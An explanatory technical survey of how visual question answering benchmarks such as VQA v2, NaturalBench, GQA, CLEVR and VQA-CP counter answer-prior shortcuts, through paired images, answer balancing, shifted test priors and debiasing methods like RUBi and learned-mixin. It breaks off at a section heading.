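In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues worked with clipart scenes because people can easily edit them. They started from the yes/no questions in the clipart part of the VQA dataset. A program that always answered "yes" scored 68.7% on these questions, and a network that read only the question scored 78.9%. Their best network that also used the scene scored 79.2%, 0.3 points more than the question-only network.

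The researchers showed online workers a scene with a question and asked them to change the scene so that the opposite answer became correct. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers had to change as little as possible, adjusting facial expressions and poses first and adding or removing objects only as a last resort. The question also had to remain valid, so to change the answer to "Is the woman sitting on a couch?", a worker could make the woman stand up but couldn't delete her.

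Workers marked 2,137 of 17,760 scenes, about 12%, as impossible to change. The clipart library contained no rain, for example, so the answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no". Some edits failed because the ten people who then answered the question did not agree with the worker's intended answer. About 20% of the items in the balanced test set had no counterpart with the opposite answer, compared with 93% in the original test set.

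After training on the balanced scenes, the question-only network scored 63.3% on the balanced test and the network that used the scene scored 74.7%. The gain from using the scene rose from 0.3 to 11.3 points. The question-only score was still above 50%, which the researchers attribute to the VQA dataset's lenient scoring rule.

### How VQA v2 paired photographs

Photographs were much harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph that already existed. They used this method to build VQA v2, the second version of the VQA dataset:

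1. An image-recognition network turned each photograph into a list of numbers. For each original, a program found the 24 photographs with the most similar numbers.
2. A worker saw these 24 photographs, the question and the original answer. The worker picked a photograph for which the question made sense but had a different answer, or selected "not possible".
3. Ten other workers answered the question about the chosen photograph, and their most common answer became the correct one.

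A question makes sense only if what it assumes about the image is true. For example, "What is the woman doing?" assumes that the photograph shows a woman.

Workers selected "not possible" for about 135,000 questions, or 22%. Often the object the question was about was so small that photographs with a similar overall appearance didn't contain it. In other cases, photographs with a different answer were rare, such as those of bananas that aren't yellow. For about 9% of questions, the ten workers gave the new photograph the same answer as the original, so the two photographs weren't complementary.

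The finished dataset had about 1.1 million image-question pairs, almost twice as many as before, and its answers were more varied. "Baseball" slightly overtook "tennis" as the most common answer to questions starting with "What sport is", and the two together made up a smaller share of answers. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread, rose by 56% on average across question types.

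Goyal and colleagues then trained and tested several models on the old and new data. These included HieCoAtt, which gives more weight to relevant words and parts of the image, and MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA competition.

| | Old training, old test | Old training, new test | New training of similar size, new test | All new training data, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
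| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

Models trained on the old data lost six to seven points on the new test. HieCoAtt and MCB both lost the most on yes/no questions, where HieCoAtt's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 67.6% and MCB's from 81.2% to 70.4%. Some of these losses could have come from the new images, since similar photographs are hard to tell apart. But the question-only network, which uses no images, lost 6.8 points, so the old answer priors must have raised its accuracy by about that much.

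Replacing the old training data with a similar amount of new data raised MCB's score by 1.9 points and the question-only model's by only 0.1. MCB's lead over the question-only model was 12.2 points on the old data, 14.6 after this training and 16.1 after training on all the new data.

### Why pairing leaves some answer priors in place

A network given only the questions still scored 44.3% overall on the official VQA v2 test, with 67.0% on yes/no questions and 31.6% on questions with numerical answers. MCB, which also used the images, scored 62.3% overall but only 38.3% on the numerical questions.

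One reason is that questions without a second photograph stayed in the dataset, and many of these have strong priors. If workers couldn't find a banana that wasn't yellow, "yellow" remained a safe guess.

Pairing also doesn't make all answers equally common. Suppose "2" is the correct answer to 40 of 100 "How many" questions, and workers find a second photograph with a different answer for every question. None of the second photographs for those 40 questions has the answer "2", but suppose 24 of those for the other 60 do. The answer "2" is then correct for 64 of 200 items, or 32%, down from 40%, but a blind model still does best by giving it. This can't happen with complete pairs of yes/no questions, because each pair has one "yes" and one "no".

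Other datasets smooth the answer frequencies directly, and VQA-CP makes them differ between training and test.

### Scoring by pair

Scoring answers in pairs can reveal differences between programs that an average over single items hides. Suppose a pair counts as correct only when both answers are correct. On yes/no pairs, a program that always answers "yes" gets 50% of single items right but 0% of pairs. A program that flips a coin for each item also averages 50% on single items, but it gets 25% of pairs right (½ × ½).

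When there are only two possible answers, the two scores also show how often a model repeated its answer:

single-item accuracy = share of pairs with both answers right + ½ × share of pairs with the same answer twice

If a model gets both answers in a pair wrong, it has swapped them. Suppose a model scores 75% on single items. If it gets both answers right in 50% of pairs, it must have given the same answer twice in the other 50%. If it gets both right in 70% of pairs, it repeated its answer in only 10% and swapped the answers in 20%.

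Zhang, Goyal and colleagues scored networks this way on their clipart scenes. The question-only network got 0% of pairs right because it always gives both scenes the same answer. Their best network with access to the scene got 9.8% right after training on the original data and 34.7% after training on the balanced data. The 9.8% is well below the 25% expected from coin flips, which means the network usually gave both scenes the same answer.

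HieCoAtt became more responsive to the image when trained on the balanced data instead of the old data. On VQA v2, the share of pairs in which it gave the same answer to both photographs fell from 59.9% to 49.4%, but the share in which it got both answers right rose only from 13.5% to 17.7%.

### Two questions about two images

Asking one question about a pair of images can't reveal whether a model ignores the question, because if the correct answers are "yes" for one image and "no" for the other, the model could get both right by reacting to the images alone. *NaturalBench* (2024) describes a test that asks two questions about each of two images to prevent this. The answer to the first question is "yes" for the first image and "no" for the second, and the answers to the second question are reversed. Some questions offer two other options instead of "yes" and "no".

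Each group therefore has four items, which can be scored in several ways:

| Strategy | Single items | One question, both images | One image, both questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Yes" to one question and "no" to the other, whatever the image | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| "Yes" for one image and "no" for the other, whatever the question | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
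| Coin flips | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |

The designers automated much of the work that VQA v2 had left to people. They started with captioned photographs and used CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a caption fits an image. If both models matched the captions of two photographs to the wrong images, the photographs were likely to be confusingly similar. The designers then used ChatGPT to write questions from the two captions. Two people checked each item, and it was kept only if both agreed on the correct answer. The main English set has 7,600 items.

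As a check for language shortcuts, GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on half of the benchmark's questions and answers, without the images, and tested on the other half. It scored no better than chance. On several older benchmarks, the same procedure raised its score well above chance.

| | Single items | One question, both images | One image, both questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
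| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 14.8% |

GPT-4o looks fairly close to people on single items, but it answered all four items in a group correctly less than half as often as people did. o3, a model from 2025, narrowed the gap to 37 points. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than o3, so its score is a poor guide to how well they could do.

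Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on 585 NaturalBench groups. It got 77.7% of single items and 30.3% of whole groups right. Fine-tuning it on 1,886 other NaturalBench pairs raised these scores to 80.6% and 38.9%. The released split had 406 images in both the training and test data, so the researchers first had to remove the test items that used them.

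### Pairs of videos

A video pair can test whether a model follows what happens over time. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) contains 55,000 multiple-choice items from nine sources, including robot recordings and psychology experiments on intuitive physics. Each video has a visually similar partner with the same question and the opposite answer, and a model scores only if it answers both correctly. People scored 92.9% and the best open model 40.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. CCTVBench applies a related idea to traffic videos.

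Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TimeBlind*, tested newer models on a different set of video pairs. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Like NaturalBench, the test has two questions for each pair, and the main score requires all four answers to be correct.

| | Single items | All four |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 48.2% |
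| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5, one frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, shuffled frames | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5, no video | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| Coin flips | 50.0% | 6.25% |

Without the video, GPT-5 scored 1.5% on whole groups, which is worse than coin flips would do. A model that always gave the same answer to the same text would score 0%, so the 1.5% probably comes from randomness in GPT-5's answers. One frame or shuffled frames helped very little, so these questions, unlike many in VideoMME, depend on the order of events.

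### The cost of good pairs

For VQA v2, workers looked through a set of 24 photographs for each of more than 600,000 questions. Other workers then gave nearly 4.8 million answers, ten for each of the roughly 479,000 photographs chosen. NaturalBench needed far less labor, but people still discarded about 800 of its first 2,000 image pairs because one caption fit both photographs.

Automation also affects which pairs end up in a test. NaturalBench contains pairs that CLIP confused. Many of the models tested on it use a version of CLIP to process images, so this selection may have made the test especially hard for them.

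A pair can also differ in ways unrelated to the question, such as brightness, and a model can exploit these differences as it could the date stamps in the earlier example. Edited clipart avoids most of them, but two photographs of different places have many. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* describes the pairs of Krojer and colleagues as automatically matched, which makes a large test practical but unintended differences more likely. For TimeBlind, two people checked that each pair of videos differed only in the intended way, which took 62.2 hours for 600 groups, or about six minutes per group.

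Zhang, Zhou and colleagues faced this problem with microscope slides of tissue, which vary in color and sharpness depending on where they were prepared and scanned. They paired slides from the same institution, taken from different patients with the same type of cancer, so that a model couldn't use those variations to tell the two slides apart.

They also measured whether answers changed in the right direction. They took the pairs where the model gave two different answers, one of them correct for the first slide, and counted how often it gave that answer for the first slide rather than the second. A model that reacts to irrelevant differences will be right about half the time, while one that recognizes the relevant finding will approach 100%.

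### Why models fail pairs

A model can fail a pair because it relies on an answer prior or because it can't see the difference between the images. TimeBlind's results at different frame rates are evidence of the second cause. The main results used one frame per second, which can miss fast movements. At five frames per second, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 48.2% to 56.2% and Qwen3-VL-235B's from 25.8% to 35.0%. The text was the same, so the models must have failed some groups at the lower rate because they lacked visual information. At ten frames per second, the scores fell to 49.7% and 26.5%.

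NaturalBench provides evidence of both causes. By the formula for pairs, LLaVA-1.5-13B gave both images the same answer for about 59% of questions and swapped the answers for about 2%. Independent mistakes on the two images would have led to swaps for about 10%, so the model had a strong tendency to repeat its answer. o3 repeated its answer for about 25% of questions and swapped the answers for about 1%, close to the 24% and 2% expected from independent mistakes. Its failures look more like occasional errors about one of the images.

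A model that gives the same answer for both images has not necessarily ignored them. NaturalBench also examined the probabilities that models gave to the two possible answers, and adjusted the cutoff between them so that each model had to answer differently for the two images. LLaVA-1.5-13B then got both images right for 86.2% of questions, up from 38.6%, and GPT-4o for 94.0%, up from 65.0%. Part of the increase is automatic, because random guessing gets both images right 50% of the time when the answers must differ, compared with 25% otherwise.

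Even so, 86.2% is far above 50%. LLaVA-1.5-13B usually gave "yes" a higher probability for the image where "yes" was correct, but the difference was often too small to change its answer. In such cases the model fails because its visual evidence is weak and its preference for one answer is strong, so either better vision or a weaker preference could correct the error.

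## Balancing question types and answer frequencies

Resampling evens out the answers in a dataset without requiring a second image for each question. A designer sorts the questions into groups, counts the answers in each group, and drops or adds questions until no answer is much more common than the others. Suppose a group of 100 yes/no questions has 75 "yes" answers and 25 "no" answers. The designer can drop 50 of the "yes" questions at random or write 50 more "no" questions. Either way, the accuracy of a program that always answers "yes" to this group falls from 75% to 50%.

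Dropping questions to balance a dataset is practical when a program writes them, because the program can write far more than the dataset needs. Two well-known balanced datasets, CLEVR and GQA, do this.

### CLEVR

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 generated images of simple scenes, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colors. The program that drew each scene also stored a complete list of its contents. Each question has a matching series of operations on that list. For "How many red things are there?", the operations select all the objects, keep the red ones and count them, which gives the correct answer without human annotators.

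The questions come from 90 families, each with its own set of operations and about four wordings. Within each family, the program used rejection sampling, discarding some candidate questions with common answers so that the remaining answers were about equally frequent. The finished dataset has almost a million questions.

Johnson and colleagues trained a network on the questions alone and compared it with a program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question.

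| Type of question | Most common answer | Question-only network |
|---|---|---|
| Size or material of an object | about 50% | about 50% |
| Shape of an object | about 33% | about 33% |
| Color of an object | about 12.5% | about 12.5% |
| Whether two objects share a property | about 50% | about 50% |
| Whether an object exists | 50% | 60% |
| How many objects there are | 35% | 42% |

The network did no better than random guessing on the first four types. It did better on existence questions, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that the length of the description may have helped. A scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube", so "no" may be more common for longer descriptions even if "yes" and "no" are equally common across the whole family.

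Counting questions are hard to balance because a scene has at most ten objects and most questions are about only some of them, so large numbers are rarely correct. The researchers therefore pushed the answer frequencies closer together but did not require them to be exactly equal. The generated dataset in *GridVQA-X* (2026) has the same limitation. Its existence questions are almost perfectly balanced, but "1" is the correct answer to 37.2% of the counting questions in one group with complex questions and sparse scenes.

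### How GQA smooths its answers

In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) applied resampling to questions about photographs. They started with 113,018 photographs, each with a list of its objects, their properties and the relations between them. A program generated about 22.7 million questions from these lists. Unlike random cubes and spheres, photographed objects have typical properties. For example, most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden.

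Each question received two labels. The global label gives the kind of answer, such as color, and the local label adds the subject, such as apple color. Both are necessary, because colors could be evenly spread over all color questions while nearly every question about an apple still had the answer "red". The smoothing works as follows:

1. Group the questions by global label and find the share of each answer in each group.
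2. List the group's answers from most to least common, with shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on.
3. Go down the list. At answer *i*, add up the shares so far to get the head, *h* = *p*₁ + ... + *p*ᵢ. The remaining answers are the tail, with share 1 − *h*.
4. If *h* / (1 − *h*) is above a chosen limit *b*, drop questions from the head at random to bring the ratio down to *b*.
5. Throughout, keep the ratio between each answer's frequency and that of the answer above it within a minimum and a maximum.
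6. Repeat the process with the local groups.

Suppose 70 of 100 questions about the color of an apple have the answer "red", and the limit *b* is 1.5. The ratio of head to tail at the first answer is 70/30, or about 2.3. Dropping 25 of the "red" questions lowers the ratio to 45/30, or 1.5, which meets the limit.

The limits in step 5 keep the answers in their original order of frequency, so "red" remains the most common color for apples. Hudson and Manning did this on purpose to preserve real-world tendencies in a weaker form. A blind model still does best by answering "red", but it gains less from doing so.

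After smoothing, they dropped more questions to control the mix of question types and removed near-duplicates. About 1.7 million questions remained, or 7.5% of the original number, and entropy rose by 72%.

| | All questions | Open questions | Existence questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the global group | 28.9% | 16.5% | 50.0% |
| Most common answer in the local group | 31.3% | 17.0% | 54.0% |
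| Question-only network | 41.1% | 22.7% | 74.3% |
| Best network with the image | 54.1% | 38.9% | 81.5% |
| People | 89.3% | 87.4% | 88.1% |

The question-only network scored 41.1% according to the paper's results table, or 42.1% according to its abstract. Either score is about ten points higher than that of a program that always gave the most common answer in each question's local group. On existence questions, the difference was 20 points. The wording of the questions must therefore contain clues that the two labels don't capture.

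### Three targets of balancing

A "balanced" dataset can have equal numbers of each question type, equally frequent answers overall, or equally frequent answers within each question type, and each kind of balance prevents a different shortcut.

| What is equal | Strategy that no longer works | Strategy that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions of each type | Scoring well overall by mastering one common type | Giving the usual answer for each type |
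| Answers over the whole test | Giving the same answer to every question | Giving the usual answer for each type |
| Answers within each type | Giving the usual answer for each type | Using other clues in the wording |

Including equal numbers of each question type prevents easy, common types from dominating the overall score, but it doesn't make any single question harder to answer from its text alone. In *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, Kafle and Kanan (2017) sorted 1.65 million questions into 12 types. More than 657,000 were about whether an object was present, and only 521 were about what an object could be used for. When every question counted equally, a simple network beat a version of MCB that lacked the part that focuses on relevant areas of the image, by 81.1% to 79.2%. Giving every type equal weight reversed the order, with the MCB version ahead by 65.8% to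 60.9%, and lowered a question-only model's score from 62.7% to 39.3%.

Of the three kinds of balancing, only making answers equally frequent within each question type keeps a model from gaining by answering "yes" to questions about clocks and "no" to questions about standing men. CLEVR and GQA both aim for this, although GQA only approximates it.

Designers can balance question types and answers together. *MoLE* (2026) describes a training set with 6,300 examples from each of ten task families. Within each family, the designers also spread the examples over answer categories, such as ranges of numbers for counting questions. When a category had too few examples, they used all of them and made up the shortfall from other categories, so some of the original imbalance can remain.

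### What balancing leaves behind

A hypothetical test has 200 questions about whether a car is moving. Each question names the camera that recorded the car.

| | "Moving" | "Stopped" |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera | 80 | 20 |
| Rear camera | 20 | 80 |
| Both cameras | 100 | 100 |

The answers are perfectly balanced for this type of question, so a program that always answers "moving" scores 50%. A program that answers "moving" for the front camera and "stopped" for the rear camera gets 160 questions right, or 80%, without using any images.

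Balance holds only for the variables that the designer used to group the questions. For any other clue *c* in the text, the best score from that clue alone is

Σ P(*c*) × max P(answer | *c*),

where the sum runs over the clue's possible values and the maximum is the share of the most common answer for each value. Here the score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

The designer can also group the questions by camera and keep 20 of each answer for each camera. The camera's name then no longer predicts the answer, but only 80 of the 200 questions remain. Other words, such as "truck" or "parking lot", may still predict the answer.

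*AGQA* (2021) tests models with generated questions about videos of everyday actions. It balanced two-answer questions by content, so that half of those about holding a dish, for example, had the answer "yes". A network called HCRN still scored 72.12% on existence questions without the videos, compared with 72.22% with them.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala's *AGQA 2.0* (2022) attributed the problem to the rest of the question. In "Were they holding a dish before opening the refrigerator?", the refrigerator suggests a kitchen, where people are more likely to hold dishes. They rebalanced the answers within narrower groups of questions, defined partly by phrases such as "before opening the refrigerator". HCRN's accuracy on existence questions then fell to 50.10% without the videos and was 50.01% with them, so its earlier success on these questions had come from the text.

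The stricter procedure kept only 2.27 million of 96.85 million questions. It was much less effective on open questions, where HCRN scored 31.24% without the videos, more than twice the 13.05% from always giving the most common answer.

Balancing within ever narrower groups eventually stops working. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four phrases that a model must classify as positive or negative: "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad". Each word appears once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so no single word predicts the answer. A model can still memorize the four phrases without learning what "not" does, and it will then fail on "not very good". If pairs of words were balanced too, a model could still rely on longer combinations. If every combination were balanced, the model would have nothing to learn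 because no part of the text would predict the answer.

That last step applies to tasks where the text is the whole input. In VQA, the text isn't supposed to determine the answer, so a designer could in principle balance every combination of words and leave the image as the only useful evidence. Complete sets of complementary images do this for yes/no questions. Resampling is harder because there are so many groups to balance. Ten clues with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, so a test with 5,000 questions would average about five per combination. Removing questions can also upset an existing balance. Brown and colleagues warn that it can create new answer priors and recommend measuring the shortcuts again afterward.

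### Why rare answers stay hard

Even in a balanced dataset, some answers remain less common than others, and models do worse on them. Kervadec and colleagues built GQA-OOD from the balanced version of GQA to measure this gap. They selected local groups whose answers were still unevenly distributed, meaning that their entropy was below 90% of the maximum for that number of answers. They counted an answer as rare if it had no more than 1.2 times the average number of questions per answer in its group. For example, in a group of 100 questions with five possible answers, an answer is rare if it is correct for 24 questions or fewer.

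| | Frequent answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 34.8% | 24.0% |
| BUTD | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| MMN | 55.5% | 48.0% |
| LXMERT | 57.7% | 49.8% |

The last three networks used the images and had trained on balanced GQA. All three did seven to eight points worse on rare answers, and the gap grew under stricter definitions of "rare". For the rarest answers, accuracy was about 30 points below the overall score. LXMERT gave a frequent answer to 25% of questions whose correct answer was rare, and to 42% under a stricter definition.

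Unreliable visual information explains much of the gap in accuracy between rare and frequent answers. Kervadec and colleagues trained a network that received a correct list of the objects in each image instead of the image, and its accuracy was almost the same for rare and frequent answers. When visual information is less reliable, a network gains more accuracy by favoring frequent answers.

Balancing the training data helps mainly with rare answers. Kervadec and colleagues trained BUTD once on balanced GQA and once on a similar number of the original, unbalanced questions. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7% and 59.8%. On rare answers, the model trained on balanced data scored 45.4%, compared with 41.9% for the other, and on the rarest it scored 24.6%, compared with 18.3%. By contrast, three training methods designed to stop networks from relying on the question alone lowered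 BUTD's accuracy on rare answers from 42.1% to between 30.8% and 35.7%.

Kafle and Kanan found a larger effect on questions about whether an object was present. A version of MCB trained on older datasets answered 86.3% of these questions correctly when the answer was "yes" but only 11.2% when it was "no". After training on their data, where the two answers were equally common, it scored 95.0% for "yes" and 92.3% for "no". The new training questions also resembled the test questions more closely, so balance may not explain all of the improvement.

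In another experiment, they trained MCB only on questions with rare answers. For every question type, it did better on such questions than a version trained on the full dataset. MCB could therefore learn rare answers, but part of its advantage was automatic, because it had never learned the common answers that would have been wrong on this test.

Newer models also have biases toward certain answers that can override visual information. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, on 957 GQA questions. Their direct answers were correct 77.8% of the time on average. When a fixed rule worked out the answers from the models' own descriptions, accuracy rose to 84.4%. The descriptions evidently contained visual information that the models did not use in their direct answers.

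Unusual cases remain difficult for some open models. In *OODBench* (2026), several scored only 51 to 62%, compared with 50% for chance, on a hard set of items unlike typical training data.

### Balanced scores and real frequencies

Balancing changes how often each answer occurs, so a model's score on a balanced dataset doesn't predict how often it will be right in use. Kafle and Kanan object that balancing every type of question would undermine the natural statistics of the world. Hudson and Manning think an educated guess is legitimate when there is no other information, which is one reason they kept GQA's answers in the same order of frequency. Schwartz and Stanovsky go further and argue that models need default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive gifts, because a question rarely states everything relevant to its answer.

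These arguments support keeping natural frequencies somewhere in the evaluation, but a score based only on them can hide serious failures. For example, if the correct answer to "Is anyone in front of the car?" is "no" 95% of the time, a driving system that always answers "no" will score 95% while missing every person in front of the car.

| | Correct when the road is clear | Correct when someone is there | Score at natural frequencies | Balanced score |
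|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 50% |
| Model A | 98% | 30% | 94.6% | 64% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 89.5% | 85% |

The program that doesn't use the image scores highest when answers keep their natural frequencies, but Model B is far ahead in the balanced score. Reporting both scores, or the accuracy for each answer, avoids choosing between them. Kervadec and colleagues similarly report accuracy separately for rare and frequent answers.

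Another option is to weight errors by how serious they are. In 100 questions at natural frequencies, Model A averages 1.9 false alarms and 3.5 missed people, while Model B averages 9.5 false alarms and one missed person. Model B is better if a miss is more than about three times as serious as a false alarm. The balanced score implicitly treats a miss as 19 times as serious, because clear roads are 19 times as common as roads with people. That weight may be far too low for a moving car and too high for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

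Weighting can also balance a score without dropping any questions. Kafle and Kanan calculated the accuracy for each answer separately, averaged the results within each question type and then averaged the types. A network called RAU scored higher than a version of MCB in ordinary accuracy (84.3% to 81.9%) but lower under this measure (41.0% to 42.2%). However, the measure gives rare answers a large weight even when very few questions test them. The 521 questions about the uses of objects have 187 different answers, an average of fewer than three questions per answer, so a few lucky guesses can noticeably change the score for that type.

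A model trained on balanced data can also be adjusted to natural frequencies afterward. Suppose such a model gives an 80% probability that someone is in front of the car, or odds of 4 to 1. Both answers were equally common in training, but on the road someone is in front of the car in 5% of cases, or odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying the model's odds by these gives 20 to 95, or a probability of about 17%. This works only if the model's probabilities are accurate and the training images for each answer are typical of those on the road. Whether 17% is enough to brake depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

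## Changing the answer frequencies between training and test

Balancing tries to remove answer priors from a dataset. Another approach leaves them in the training set but changes them in the test set, so that a model that has memorized the usual answers gets many questions wrong. Agrawal and colleagues did this in 2017 with VQA-CP (short for "changing priors"). For questions that begin with "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

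For several years, VQA-CP was the standard test for training methods meant to stop networks from relying on the question alone. These methods typically raised accuracy by 5 to 20 points. Later experiments showed that much of the increase came from exploiting VQA-CP's reversed answer frequencies, and that the increase mostly disappeared on other tests.

### How VQA-CP splits the data

VQA-CP has two versions, one made from the original VQA dataset and one from VQA v2. A program builds each of them as follows:

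1. Pool the questions from the dataset's training and validation sets. The official test set is no use here, because its answers are not public.
2. Group the questions by type, meaning their first few words, and by correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go in the same group if both answers are "white", but in different groups if the dog is black.
3. Add a whole group to the test set. Then find the unassigned group that covers the most words that occur in the test groups but not yet in the training groups, and add it to the training set. Repeat.
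4. Stop when the test set has about a third of the questions, and put the remaining groups in the training set.

Because the groups stay whole, a question type never has the same correct answer in both sets. Step 3 ensures that the training set still contains most of the words a network needs for the test. In the second version, the training questions contain 99% of the words in the test questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers. The photographs in both sets come from the same collection, so a fall in accuracy can't be due to unfamiliar kinds of image.

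Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested several networks on VQA v2 and then on VQA-CP v2. The networks included SAN, which narrows down the relevant part of the image in two steps, and NMN, which assembles a different network for each question from a set of modules.

| | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question-only network | 43.0% | 16.0% |
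| NMN | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| SAN | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% |

The program in the first row scored above zero only because the people who answered the questions sometimes disagreed. Every network lost more than 20 points. MCB's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 41.0% on yes/no questions and from 37.5% to 12.0% on questions with numerical answers, but only from 51.8% to 40.6% on the rest. Its yes/no score was worse than flipping a coin, so the training priors must have led it to wrong answers.

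A network that uses the image can still score low on VQA-CP, because it may rely on the answer frequencies it learned in training when the visual evidence is unclear.

Agrawal and colleagues also proposed GVQA, a network based on SAN that has separate parts for recognizing what is in the relevant area of the image and for working out what kind of answer the question calls for. GVQA scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, about six points more than SAN, but on VQA v2 it scored about four points less.

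### RUBi: masking the predictions

GVQA required a special design, whereas most later methods could be added to any network. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, attached a question-only branch to a network during training. For each possible answer, the branch produces a value between 0 and 1, which is higher if the question alone makes the answer likely. These values form a mask, which multiplies the network's own scores:

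masked scores = *f*(*q*, *I*) ⊙ σ(*m*(*q*))

Here *f*(*q*, *I*) is the network's list of scores for question *q* and image *I*, and *m*(*q*) is the branch's list. The function σ converts each of the branch's values to a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists element by element. The researchers train the model to reduce the loss, which for one question is −ln P(correct answer), calculated from the masked scores. After training, they remove the branch and use the network's own scores.

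In an example from Cadene and colleagues, the question is "What color is the banana?" and most bananas in the training data are yellow. The mask has a value of 0.8 for "yellow" and lower values for other colors. With a photograph of a yellow banana, the mask raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. With a green banana, the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.50 to about 0.30, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The loss on the green banana is now 20 times the loss on the yellow one, up from about three times without the mask, so training concentrates on the example where the question alone suggests the wrong answer.

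On VQA-CP v2, RUBi raised the accuracy of the researchers' own network from 38.5% to 47.1%. Resampling the training questions so that answers were equally common within each question type, as in the previous section, raised it only to 42.1%. RUBi's gains came entirely from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7%, and numerical questions, where it rose from 12.8% to 20.3%. Accuracy on all other questions stayed at 43.2%.

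RUBi helped less with BUTD (also called UpDn), a widely used network that detects the objects in an image and gives more weight to those relevant to the question. RUBi raised BUTD's overall accuracy from 39.7% to 44.2%, but lowered its accuracy on questions other than yes/no and numerical ones from 46.1% to 39.6%.

### Learned-mixin: combining two models

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a bias model that saw only the question type, such as "What color is the". They then trained a main network together with it. In the simplest version, training multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer:

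*p̂* ∝ *p* × *b*

Here *p* is the main network's probability, *b* is the bias model's, and *p̂* is the combined probability used to calculate the loss. This stage trains only the main network, which then answers the test questions without the bias model.

Suppose nine of ten training bananas are yellow and one is green, so the bias model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1. The main network is still untrained and gives each answer 0.5. The combined probability of the correct answer is then 0.9 for a yellow banana and 0.1 for the green one. Each example changes the network's scores in proportion to how far this probability falls short of 1. The nine yellow bananas together push the scores toward "yellow" with a strength of 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the green one pushes them equally hard toward "green" (1 × 0.9 = 0.9). These pushes cancel out, so the network doesn't learn to prefer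 "yellow" regardless of the image. In ordinary training, without the bias model, the strengths would be 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 toward "yellow" and 0.5 toward "green".

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the question type and the rest of the example give independent evidence about the answer. They often don't. Questions that begin with "Is this a" usually have the answer "no", but a network that reads all of "Is this a photo or painting?" can tell that "no" doesn't fit. In the version called learned-mixin, the main network therefore decides how much weight to give the bias model for each question:

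*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) log *b*)

The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The weight *g*(*x*) is log(1 + exp(*w* · *h*)), where *h* is the network's internal summary of the example *x* and *w* is a list of learned numbers. The formula prevents negative weights, which would reverse the bias model's predictions. A weight of 1 gives the simple product, and a weight of 0 removes the bias model's influence. The network learned a weight of 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the usual answer "no" was correct, and 0.00 for the question about the painting.

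The network can defeat the method by setting every weight close to 0 and learning the bias itself. To discourage this, a further version, learned-mixin+H, adds a penalty to the loss:

*R* = λ*H*(softmax(*g*(*x*) log *b*))

*H* is entropy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Smaller weights spread the bias model's contribution more evenly over the answers, which increases the penalty.

BUTD scored 39.2% on VQA-CP v2 with ordinary training, 39.9% with the simple product, 48.7% with learned-mixin and 52.1% with learned-mixin+H. Clark and colleagues used the test set to choose the strength of the penalty in learned-mixin+H, and acknowledged this as an important caveat.

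Counterfactual methods change the training examples instead. CSS, for example, hides the objects or words that an answer depends on and teaches the network that the original answer no longer applies. Researchers often combined it with learned-mixin+H.

### Guessing the reverse of the training answers

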